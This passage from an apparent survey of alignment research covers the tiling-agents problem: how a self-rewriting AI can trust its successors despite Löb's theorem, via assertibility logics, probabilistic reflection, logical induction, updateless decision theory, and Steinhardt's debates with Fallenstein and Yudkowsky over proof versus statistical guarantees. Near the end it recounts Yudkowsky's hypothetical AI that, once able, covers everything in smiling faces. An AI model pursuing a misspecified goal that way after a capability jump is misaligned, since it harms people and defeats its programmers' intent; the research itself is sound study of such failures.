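2. **Coherent general belief.** If the agent proves that it can prove every single case of a general claim, it accepts the general claim.
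3. **Trust in itself on reflection.** If the agent proves that it could prove a statement, it can act on the statement without producing the proof.
4. **Equal trust in outside copies.** The agent trusts a proof that another machine has found by the same reasoning as much as a proof of its own.

They claimed that their constructions met only the first two, and both constructions fail the last two. An agent using T₀ trusts T₁ but not T₀, so it has the same trouble as an agent on the tower with its old records and with equal partners. With parametric polymorphism, an agent that proves a theorem itself can conclude that the theorem is true, but from a record or report of a proof it can conclude only that the theorem is true if κ > 0.

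Weaver showed that even the second requirement is impossible as stated. His counterexample, which uses the numbers that don't encode a proof of 0 = 1, applies to every consistent system that contains Peano arithmetic and has axioms a computer can recognise. The descending theories do satisfy a weaker version, in which T₀ proves the general claim if it proves that T₁ can prove every case.

The constructions meet the first requirement, which Löb's theorem had seemed to rule out, so a consistent, endless line of proof-based agents is possible. But a designer would have to accept either an agent that believes ZF is inconsistent or one whose guarantees all depend on an unexplained number. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* states in its abstract that "technical methods" can avoid the obstacle but that the puzzles behind it are "only partially addressed". Some later work, including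 Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), studies agents that maximise expected utility instead of requiring proofs.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's own solution adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, one that an agent has a perfect rational justification for asserting. The agent may infer from P that P is assertible, but it may not infer P from the fact that P is assertible. Weaver then changes the rule for action so that if P would permit an action, "P is assertible" permits it too.

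With suitable axioms, the system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. A machine can then act on its assistant's report that a proof exists. It can also act when it knows only that an action is either safe or provably safe, because the action's safety is assertible either way. If it can prove that every case of a general claim is provable, it can prove that the claim is assertible.

Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent never infers that a statement is true from its being assertible. Weaver also has to give up part of ordinary logic, the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, the first inference would make it assertible, which contradicts what L says. So L is false, and "L is false" is assertible. Adding that L is either assertible or not would then lead to a proof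 that a contradiction is assertible. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

Handing over control is harder. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to avoid the handover by letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a self-rewriting machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change.

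If the successor has to act, Weaver uses an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The first agent acts if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible to depth κ₁, meaning that "the agent achieves the goal" holds with "it is assertible that" placed in front of it κ₁ times. The successor only has to prove this to depth κ₂. The first agent knows that whatever its successor proves is assertible, which adds one layer and brings the depth back to κ₁.

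Ordinary whole numbers can't decrease forever, but they can satisfy any finite part of the list. Since a proof can use only finitely many axioms, the list introduces no contradiction. Weaver assumes, without proving it, that his earlier results carry over to the system with these constants. He thought Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions were clever but had a "nonstandard flavor". He thought this was probably unavoidable unless someone fundamentally changed the problem.

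### Agents that may not know what they know

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for the same difficulty in the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. These usually include positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. The proof of Löb's theorem uses the corresponding fact about provability, □P → □□P. The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem then implies that it knows everything, including falsehoods.

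Ahrenbach proposes two logics without positive introspection. They also leave out negative introspection, the principle that an agent knows when it doesn't know something, because including it would bring positive introspection back. In the stronger logic, an agent believes a claim only if it considers it possible that it knows the claim is true. In the weaker one, the agent needs only some evidence that it knows this. Ahrenbach thinks these limits make the agents more like people, who don't always know whether they know something.

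A proof-based agent can't avoid the obstacle this way, because □P → □□P holds in any system with enough arithmetic to check its own proofs. Ahrenbach also doesn't consider agents that build successors.

Ahrenbach's two logics also have a problem with self-reference that doesn't involve positive introspection. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know L, which makes L true. This is a proof of L, and in both logics the agent knows everything that can be proved, so it knows L. Logicians call this contradiction the knower paradox. To avoid it, Ahrenbach would have to exclude sentences like L, which he wants his agents to understand, or give up one of the principles about knowledge that he keeps.

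## Tiling for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper left open what happens when an agent acts on probabilities. A proof stays valid when an agent adds axioms or observations, so a successor that knows more than its builder can still prove whatever the builder proved. But new evidence can lower a probability, so a successor may reject a plan that its builder approved.

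For example, an agent might think a bridge design is 96% likely to be safe and know that its successor will test a model of the bridge. The test has a 90% chance of raising the estimate to 99% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 69%. The average is still 96%, as it has to be if the agent's estimates are consistent. But if both agents follow the rule "build anything at least 95% likely to be safe", the first agent approves the bridge and its successor has a 10% chance of refusing it.

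An agent that maximises expected utility can accept this. If a safe bridge is worth 10 and an unsafe one is worth −100, building immediately is worth 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 100 = 5.6. Leaving the decision to the successor is worth about 8, because the successor will build only after a good test. The builder does better with a successor that may change its mind, if the builder can trust the successor's estimates. Löb's theorem prevented a proof-based agent from trusting its successor in this way.

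### Probabilities of one's own probabilities

To reason about its later estimates, an agent needs a language for describing its own probabilities, and such a language allows paradoxes. For example, an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly can't consistently assign one to the sentence G, "I give G a probability below 30%". If it gives G less than 30%, G is true and the probability should be 100%. If it gives G 30% or more, G is false and the probability should be 0. In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski used a similar paradox to show that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences.

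Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way round the paradox at MIRI's first workshop on logic and probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Their system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, and its language has a symbol for P, so it can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. The two levels are connected by a reflection principle, which holds for all fractions *a* and *b*:

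if a < P(φ) < b, then P( a < P("φ") < b ) = 1

If the system gives φ a probability of exactly 0.3, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any closer pair of limits around 0.3, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.3. Its beliefs about its own probabilities are therefore correct to any chosen precision, but may not be exact.

This is enough to deal with G. The system gives G a probability of 0.3, and it gives the same probability to the claim that G's probability is a tiny amount below 0.3. G is exactly that claim, so the two numbers agree.

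Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but their proof doesn't show how to calculate one. Demski and colleagues call the system computationally infeasible.

### Löb's theorem with a margin

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replaced "T proves P" with "the agent gives P a probability of at least 1 − *a*", where *a* is a small margin, and observed that Löb's theorem then fails.

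The original proof relies on the fact that if T proves P, T also proves that it proves P. The probabilistic version loses a little precision at this step. An agent that gives P a probability of exactly 99% can be certain that this probability is above 98.99%, or above 98.9999%, but not that it is at least 99%.

That small loss stops the proof. The self-referential sentence L now means "if the agent gives L a probability of at least 99%, then P". The agent can still show that P follows if it gives L slightly more than 99%. To conclude that L is true, it would have to show that P also follows at exactly 99%, which it can't do.

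Armstrong also had a counterexample to the theorem itself, the sentence "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 99%, then 0 = 1". The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it gives 0 = 1 a probability of 0 and is certain that this probability is below 1%. The "if" clause is therefore false, which makes the whole sentence true. The agent can be certain of the sentence without believing that 0 = 1.

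The same reasoning applies to entering 3 and 5 in the register puzzle. The proof-based agent A1 was stuck because it couldn't rule out that T proved this entry safe. A probabilistic agent knows that it gives the entry almost no chance of being safe.

Replacing knowledge with belief would not be enough without the margin. Ahrenbach found that standard logics of belief also become inconsistent when an agent can form self-referential sentences, even though they allow the agent to have false beliefs. An agent in these logics either believes a claim or doesn't, and it knows exactly which claims it believes.

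Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic agents could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small bound. But as Demski and colleagues point out, he didn't prove that any such agent would tile.

### Trusting later estimates

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, describes a logical inductor, a method that a computer could in principle run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It revises these probabilities every day as it proves more theorems and has more time to compute. It works like a betting market, in which a statement's probability is the price of a bet on it. By definition, no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss.

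The word "efficiently" means that Garrabrant and his co-authors require only that the inductor not be *easy* to exploit. Traditional arguments for the laws of probability imagine a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the bettor's beliefs and offers bets that are certain to cost the bettor money. But someone who has calculated the billionth digit of π can take money from anyone who hasn't, and this doesn't show that the loser was irrational.

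This condition leads to a form of self-trust. A logical inductor learns to make its current estimate of a quantity match the average of the estimates it expects to make later. If its prices were predictably going to rise, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying early and selling later. The inductor also learns to defer to its later estimates. If it is told only that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it will now give that statement a probability of roughly 90% or more.

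Weaver's machine had to fetch and check its assistant's proof, even though it already knew the proof existed. A logical inductor can become more confident in a statement just by learning that it will be confident later, without seeing the reasoning.

As in Christiano's system, avoiding paradox requires a little imprecision. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) says the inductor has only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs. The paradox can arise from a sequence of sentences whose *n*th member means "on day *n*, I give this sentence less than 50%". According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the inductor's probabilities for these sentences get extremely close to 50%, sometimes just above and sometimes just below, and no fast method can predict which. If the inductor could learn which side its later estimate would fall on, it would sometimes have to disagree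 with that estimate.

These guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and that it may be completely confident and wrong a finite number of times. The self-trust results also concern an inductor's beliefs about its own later beliefs, whereas an agent has to choose actions and may build a successor that reasons differently. Demski has since worked on part of that problem. According to the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, he models human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another to study when one should trust the other.

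### Agents that choose by expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove several tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define one agent as trusting another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if the agent at each moment trusts the agent it will be later.

Many ordinary decision theories fail this test. In one example, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse. But if that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would turn itself into one that pays.

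Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. An agent that follows UDT picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything, so it pays after heads without first modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues represent an agent as a table that lists an action for every possible observation, with its memories counted as part of the observation. A self-modifying action overwrites entries in the table. For every such action, the agent can also take one that looks the same from outside but leaves the table unchanged. For example, a robot can solder its own circuits or pretend to.

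The easiest result is for UDT 1.1, a version in which the agent chooses the whole table at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does, not on how it came to do it. Any table that includes rewrites then scores the same as a table without them that leads to the same behaviour, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the rewrites.

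They found this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later decision. This approach also violates the Vingean principle that a builder can't foresee everything its successor will do.

### Why a UDT 1.0 agent leaves itself alone

Dai's earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each entry separately, without knowing what the others will be. This is more realistic, but it can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that its other press is red, it will press red, although green both times would be better. Such an agent would have good reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

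The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* covers UDT 1.0 agents that don't have this problem. For example, suppose a robot acts once in the morning and once in the evening. In the morning it could solder a circuit that will force it to close a valve in the evening. The theorem shows that it doesn't prefer this to every ordinary morning action:

1. Soldering the circuit is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder it and then closing the valve anyway. This is a more detailed version of the fairness assumption.
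2. That combination can't be worth more than the best possible combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening action.
3. The robot may not know which evening action belongs to the best combination. But if it supposes that it will take that action, whatever it is, it expects at least as much utility as the best combination would give. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value).
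4. The evening action that looks best on its own is also the one that belongs to the best combination. This assumption excludes cases like the two buttons.
5. The robot knows that in the evening it will take whichever action looks best on its own. Supposing that it will do so therefore adds nothing to what it already believes.

Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary morning action. The robot only has to know how it will choose in the evening, not what it will do. It may still be indifferent between soldering and not soldering, because the theorem rules out only a strict preference for the rewrite.

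### The assumption that carries the weight

Most of the robot's trust in itself comes from step 3. Suppose it thinks the best combination is worth 10, but that its evening calculation has a 20% chance of choosing something worth nothing. Leaving the decision until evening is then worth only 8. If it already knows that closing the valve is the right choice, it will prefer to solder the circuit to guarantee that choice. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this doubt about the evening calculation.

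Demski and colleagues call the assumption "rather strong". They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent doesn't have to predict its later action, but its estimate of the action's value must be at least as high as if it could predict the action. They think this almost violates the Vingean principle.

The theorem also covers only rewrites that change a single entry in the table, can't force further rewrites, and are certain to work. Demski and colleagues expect to relax the first two limits considerably, but think some limits will remain for agents that learn from experience. An agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

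They call their results "mathematical sketches" and want to rebuild them for an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs. They start from logical induction, but it fits poorly with UDT because UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which are a logical inductor's worst. They would therefore like the agent to behave as though it had updated whenever it loses nothing by doing so.

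For example, in a variation on Omega's game, the coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. If Omega predicts only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. But if Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever tosses it saw. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to make a logical inductor reason this way about its own calculations.

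### An agent that learns to trust itself

A later unreviewed paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, starts from the weakest step. It allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount ε and proves that the agent then prefers a rewrite to its best ordinary action by at most ε. In the valve example, the robot undervalues its evening choice by 2, so no rewrite can look more than 2 better than the best ordinary action.

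The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices and compares its estimates with the rewards it receives. Under further assumptions, the average shortfall and the average preference for rewriting both tend to zero. One set of assumptions requires the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent. Another instead requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, but less and less often. The agent can learn what rewrites are worth without carrying them out. For example, the robot can pretend to solder the circuit, then close the valve itself in the evening and see what happens.

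An average that tends to zero still allows an unlimited number of mistakes. An agent that errs only in rounds numbered by perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) is wrong in a shrinking fraction of rounds, but it makes 31,622 mistakes in the first billion. This may be acceptable in a repeated game where each mistake does little harm, but it is much less reassuring if one mistake can permanently change the agent's goal.

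The new theorems also keep the rule that a rewrite changes only one entry. They don't cover a successor with its own inductor and therefore its own estimates, a case the paper leaves open.

### Endorsement and correctness

These results remove one reason to think an AI couldn't keep its goal. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent that uses probabilities from approving a successor equal to itself, and such an agent doesn't need Herreshoff's strange belief about set theory or Fallenstein's unexplained number κ. Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that those properties tile, than have the agent prove every action safe.

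However, a tiling theorem shows only that an agent would endorse its successor. The probabilities in *Understanding Trust* are the agent's own beliefs, and an agent with bad beliefs may confidently endorse a bad successor. Even the theorem's best case is limited, because the later decision uses the same rule and initial beliefs as the earlier one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, describes a harder version of the problem, in which the successor must be trustworthy despite being more intelligent than its builder.

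A logical inductor trusts itself in the sense that it doesn't expect its later estimates to be wrong in any particular direction, but they can still be wrong by a lot. Even if an agent estimates the risk of each rewrite exactly right, the total risk still grows with every rewrite.

An agent that maximises expected utility may even accept this knowingly. Suppose each rewrite increases what the agent can achieve by 1% but has a one in a thousand chance of destroying its goal and leaving it with nothing. Each rewrite then multiplies expected value by 1.01 × 0.999, a gain of about 0.9%, so the agent approves it. After 10,000 rewrites, the expected value has grown by a factor of about 7 × 10³⁸, but the chance that the goal has survived is only about one in 22,000. An agent whose utility function has an upper limit would stop sooner, because the remaining gain would eventually be too small to justify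 the risk.

Christiano would reply that an agent with human values would turn down these gambles if people would. That may be right, but then the agent's safety depends on how well its utility function captures people's attitude to risk. Tiling would preserve the utility function even if it were reckless.

Probabilistic agents can still use proofs. Suppose an agent is 99.9% confident that the formal system T is sound. It proves in T that its successor will take only actions proved safe in T, and it approves the successor with 99.9% confidence. A proof-based agent couldn't do this, because it would have to prove that T is sound. If every later agent also relies on T, they all share the same 0.1% risk that T is unsound, so the risk doesn't grow with the number of rewrites.

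## Could statistics or program analysis do the work of proof?

Jacob Steinhardt doubted that a self-rewriting agent needed proof to be confident in its rewrites. In 2013 he argued the point with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein in comments on LessWrong, and later with Yudkowsky in person. He preferred tools from statistics and from program analysis, which works out what software will do without running it on every input.

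### How many trials testing takes

When Yudkowsky announced his paper with Herreshoff, he ruled out statistical testing for rewrites that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that interprets the goal. The arithmetic is on his side if the permitted risk is very small. Suppose a tester puts a rewrite through *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is

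(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. The tester can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One in 3,000 | 9,000 | 6 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| One in 100 billion | 300 billion | 570,000 years |

The first row shows roughly the risk an agent could accept if it made only tens of improvements, as Christiano expected. The last row shows Fallenstein's figure for billions of rewrites. A million machines in parallel could finish those 300 billion trials in about seven months, but the agent would have to run them again for the next rewrite.

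Steinhardt asked why a statistical guarantee wouldn't be enough if it limited the chance of failure to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky asked what method could establish such a limit without 10¹⁰⁰ trials. He made an exception for mathematical problems where each trial has an independent 50% chance of exposing any fault. In some tests for prime numbers, for example, a number that isn't prime has at least an even chance of failing each random check, so its chance of passing 333 of them is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nobody has a comparable check for altered goals, which may affect an agent's behaviour in only one situation in a million.

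Steinhardt answered that the number of samples depends on the guarantee, and that he could be just as confident that two averages differed by less than 0.01 with far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ samples. He was right, since for scores between 0 and 1, about 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate an average to within 0.01 with less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of error. But an average that is correct to within 0.01 doesn't rule out a catastrophe in one case out of a hundred. Ruling out rare failures takes a great many samples, even though extra confidence takes few.

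Steinhardt's better argument was that if a problem has no structure, sampling can't rule out rare failures, but nobody can prove anything about it either. If it has enough structure for strong proofs about rewrites, he thought it unimaginative to assume that statisticians couldn't use that structure too. Yudkowsky didn't object in principle, and said he would accept a conditionally independent failure chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from any statistical technique whose assumptions were true.

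Another commenter pointed out that proof couldn't meet that standard either, because the computer running the theorem prover would fail far more often than once in 10¹⁰⁰ runs.

### Context change

Yudkowsky distrusted the assumption that the trials resemble what comes later. A context change is a shift in an agent's abilities or surroundings that makes earlier tests a poor guide to its later behaviour. Becoming superintelligent would be an extreme case. Every trial before that point involves an agent that can't yet do most of what it eventually will, so the trials aren't a sample of the conditions that matter.

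Let δ be the most by which the change can alter the probability of any event. Then

failure rate afterwards ≤ failure rate in testing + δ

If δ is 1%, a tester who has seen 300 billion clean trials still can't rule out a 1% failure rate after the change. To keep the guarantee of at most one failure in 100 billion, the tester would have to know that the two sets of conditions match to about that precision, and more trials under the old conditions can't establish this. The formula gives the worst case, and the agent may behave well after the change, but any reason to expect that would have to come from an understanding of the agent rather than from the test results.

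Fallenstein asked how Steinhardt's statistical methods would help with a distant descendant of today's AI that has whole solar systems of computing material. Its designers might want to know that it won't run simulations that happen to contain suffering beings. No present system could run such a simulation even by accident, so there is nothing to sample. She thought only fairly abstract reasoning could support a conclusion about that descendant without dictating the details of how it works.

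Steinhardt pointed out to Yudkowsky that some statistical tests don't assume independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Those tests still need some other assumption about how later cases relate to earlier ones, and the disagreement was about whether anyone could justify such an assumption across a change this large.

### A score that never falls on average

Steinhardt said he would first try a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. He wanted a process in which the chance of a step away from failure always balances the chance of a step towards it. An agent could then face some risk at every rewrite without being nearly certain to fail in the end.

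Let Xₜ be a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the agent after *t* rewrites, where 0 means that it has permanently lost its goal. Suppose the agent makes only rewrites that, given everything known at the time, don't lower the expected score. (Strictly, this makes the score a submartingale, since it may also rise on average.)

1. No rewrite lowers the expected score, so the average of Xₜ over everything that might happen is at least X₀, the score at the start.
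2. If the agent has failed by then, Xₜ is 0. If it hasn't, Xₜ is at most 1. The average of Xₜ therefore can't exceed the chance that the agent hasn't failed.
3. The chance of getting through *t* rewrites is therefore at least X₀.
4. The same bound holds for every *t*, so the chance of never failing is also at least X₀.

An agent that starts with a score of 0.99 thus has at least a 99% chance of keeping its goal forever. For example, its first rewrite might carry a 0.5% risk of failure. If the rewrite succeeds, the agent's score has to rise to 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, to balance that risk. The next rewrite can carry a risk of 0.25%, the one after that 0.13%, and so on. Every rewrite carries some risk, but the total risk over an endless series is only 1%.

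The cap of 1 on the score limits the risks the agent can take. With a score of 0.99, it can't take a risk above 1% at the next rewrite, because success couldn't raise the score enough to compensate. If it runs the same risk at every rewrite, however small, no score above 0 can satisfy the condition, since the agent will almost certainly fail eventually. A martingale therefore describes a way for an agent to escape the compounding-failure argument, but doesn't refute the argument.

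In her interview with MIRI, Fallenstein called Steinhardt's suggestion a more flexible version of her own limit on the risk per rewrite. An agent could take slightly larger risks in certain circumstances, but it would still need extremely high confidence in most of its rewrites.

Fallenstein had worked through the idea on LessWrong with a story about the leader of an intergalactic civilisation. The civilisation's score is the share of the universe's resources it controls, and if the score falls to 0, it stays there. If the leader finds a strategy that never lowers the expected share, a civilisation that starts with most of the resources will probably last forever. Applying this to AI would require replacing the share of resources with a measure of the agent's quality that reaches 0 exactly when there is a catastrophe, and Fallenstein didn't know what that measure could be. She thought the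 proposal mostly restated the aim, a good chance of never failing, without explaining how to achieve it.

Steinhardt accepted that martingales might "just" rephrase the problem, but he thought the rephrasing was important because it suggested methods. For instance, an agent might take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. Its designers could define a single quantity that combined the danger to humanity with what the agent still didn't know about the world and about what people want. The agent would refuse any action that raised the expected value of this quantity.

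Steinhardt had used such techniques himself in a paper on verifying systems subject to random disturbances. To verify that a robot will stay upright in gusts of wind, for example, engineers can measure the wind, write equations for the robot's motion, and look for a score based on its angle and speed. Nobody had such equations or such a score for an agent's goal. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where to begin, or where the basic statistical guarantees would come from if every context change could break them.

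There is also a difficulty with errors in the score. Steinhardt's condition uses subjective probabilities that the designers have reason to think are well calibrated. Suppose they are slightly off, so that each rewrite really lowers the expected score by one part in a billion. The guarantee after *N* rewrites is then only

0.99 × (1 − 10⁻⁹)^N

or about 36% after a billion. The agent would need a score that is accurate to much better than one part in a billion at each rewrite, or whose errors don't all push the same way. That is close to the confidence Yudkowsky wanted from proof.

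### Choosing successors that are easy to verify

In another LessWrong discussion, Steinhardt objected that the Löbian obstacle seemed far removed from practice. Programmers routinely prove facts about software, even though no procedure can do this for every program. He thought that if MIRI expected such limits to be a problem for a human-level AI, it should explain why existing tools, or their successors, would not be enough.

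Fallenstein thought the example was "pretty terrible". MIRI already accepted the point, which Yudkowsky had made about chips. The obstacle arose in the soundness step because an agent has to trust its successor's proofs, not because some programs are too hard to prove safe.

Steinhardt then described a concrete method for a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its record of the world, and calculates its utility. A rewrite replaces the routine that chooses actions. The agent tries to prove that, after some point, the new routine will always give higher utility than the old one would have. Like a chip designer, the agent can pick a routine that is easy to reason about.

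For example, suppose the agent runs a pump that fills a water tank, and a new routine would decide when to switch the pump on. The water can stand at infinitely many depths. The agent can divide them into four ranges: low, middle, high and overflowing. For each range, it lists every range that could come next under the new routine, even if only a single depth could lead there. Suppose the list is:

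- low can lead to low or middle;
- middle can lead to low, middle or high;
- high can lead to middle or high.

No path from low leads to overflowing, so a tank that starts low will never overflow. A computer can check this because there are only four ranges. The list may include steps that never happen, so the agent may reject a safe routine, but it won't approve one that lets the tank overflow.

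Steinhardt expected the objection that an agent limited to such simple proofs couldn't improve much. He replied that these techniques had been extraordinarily successful on fairly complex systems. If they weren't enough, the agent could accept any kind of proof, as long as every proposed rewrite came with one showing it was safe. The agent would miss some safe rewrites that nobody could prove safe, but he didn't think that was much of a restriction. A commenter who worked in program analysis described the same strategy of choosing what one has to verify, saying that undecidability is a constant nuisance in the field and that specialists design languages and methods in which it can't arise.

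Fallenstein answered that MIRI had started by demanding a proof with every rewrite. She asked Steinhardt to consider a long series in which AI number 1 builds number 2, and so on up to number 1,000,000. The designers of number 1 can't examine number 1,000,000, whose builder will be far more intelligent than they are and will use principles they don't understand. They can only argue that number 1,000,000 must be safe because number 999,999 builds only safe successors, which is true because number 999,998 builds only safe successors, and so on back to the beginning. Number 1 isn't especially intelligent either, so it needs the same argument before it builds number 2. To make that argument, number 1 has to believe that whatever its successors prove about safety is true.

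She contrasted this with how current tools verify software. They can show that a loop will end because a counter goes down by one on each pass, but they don't show that a program will reason correctly about a program it is going to write. Steinhardt's own scheme relied on the belief that a rewrite with a safety proof is safe, and she saw no reason why the designers should be able to reason this way when the agent couldn't.

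Steinhardt's method could still work in many cases despite the reply. Another commenter imagined a robot arm baking cakes in a box that also contains a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes anything that has a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The commenter asked whether the module would have to forbid the robot to replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one. It wouldn't if the robot could compare the two programs, because the robot could prove that both routines always return the same list without proving anything about its own future proofs. Many useful rewrites may be like this. Fallenstein's point applies when the successor will redesign itself in ways its builder can't foresee, because the comparison then has to cover those later redesigns too.

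### An emulated human who rewrites himself

Steinhardt's other example was that people predict their own future behaviour reasonably well without running into Löb's theorem, and he asked why an AI should be different. One reply was that human mistakes are mostly local. A person who wrongly predicts how he'll behave at a party is wrong about one evening, but an agent that wrongly predicts the effect of changing its decision-making code may behave differently in every situation from then on.

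Fallenstein turned the example into a challenge. Suppose researchers make a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a software copy of his brain. The copy tries to become superintelligent while keeping his values, so that it can save the world. It has to make billions of mostly small changes to itself, and it checks each one by careful but fallible human reasoning. Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The copy might go ahead and end up with very different values, or stop working altogether. Or it might think hard about how much confidence each change requires, realise that ordinary reasoning can't provide it, and not make a billion changes. She thought the copy, like an AI, would need formally verified proofs.

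Fallenstein said that a convincing case for the copy's success would make her think the Löbian obstacle less important. Steinhardt didn't try to make one, because he thought the emulation described their disagreement poorly. He complained that MIRI's case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and that nobody had produced concrete examples of the problem. His own work on AI and verification suggested the opposite conclusion. Fallenstein replied that she could describe toy agents that ran into the obstacle but not a realistic self-rewriting AI that did, because she couldn't write down a realistic AI of any kind.

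Fallenstein then guessed that Steinhardt agreed human reasoning was too unreliable for billions of rewrites, but took its existence as a sign that some other kind of safe enough reasoning was possible, one closer to human thought than to logic and unaffected by Löb's theorem. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, though he would add some hedges. Fallenstein could imagine such reasoning but didn't think it very likely. She also asked how anyone would find it. She argued that AI researchers wouldn't find a safe kind by accident unless nearly every kind of reasoning except the human kind was easy to make safe, and she thought the search might as well start close to logic.

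Both had shifted their positions somewhat by this point. Steinhardt wasn't defending human reasoning as good enough, and Fallenstein wasn't claiming that only logic could work. But the challenge matters only if the copy needs billions of separate changes, which Christiano denied.

### The conversation of 27 October 2013

That October, Steinhardt, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and later head of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited and paraphrased transcript the following January.

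Steinhardt said he had the impression that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says," Yudkowsky answered. If draws from a barrel really were independent and identically distributed, and a thousand had gone well, he would trust the next one to have less than a one in a thousand chance of failing. (This fits Laplace's rule, which gives the next draw a 1/1,002 chance of failing if all failure rates seem equally likely at first. The 95% bound of 3/n is more cautious and allows a failure rate of up to 0.3%.) He distrusted extending the guarantee from the barrel to something else. He did not think that trying a policy 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world was drawing from the same barrel.

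He also doubted that anyone could test the parts of a complicated AI and calculate that the whole had a 90% chance of working. Anyone who could do that could probably reach 99.99999% with a little more effort, and he would have been happy with such a figure.

To illustrate context change, Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy, and its programmers see it produce happiness 10,000 times. Then it becomes able to make smiling faces directly, and it covers everything in them. Steinhardt called this AI extraordinarily dysfunctional, and Amodei thought its picture of the world must be very brittle. Yudkowsky replied that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smile perfectly well and achieved its goal both before and after the change, but the programmers had misunderstood what it was doing.

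Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. Amodei added that safety and competence might go together, because a badly built AI would break down before it could do much damage. Yudkowsky accepted this for beliefs but not for goals. An AI that thinks things fall upwards will soon notice its mistake, because "reality bites back". But if a fault changes a tenth of its utility function, nothing in the world contradicts the new values, and the AI can't use the other nine-tenths to detect the error. This is a strong reply to Steinhardt's point about robustness, because coping well with change shows that an AI can correct its beliefs but isn't evidence that its goal is the one its programmers intended.

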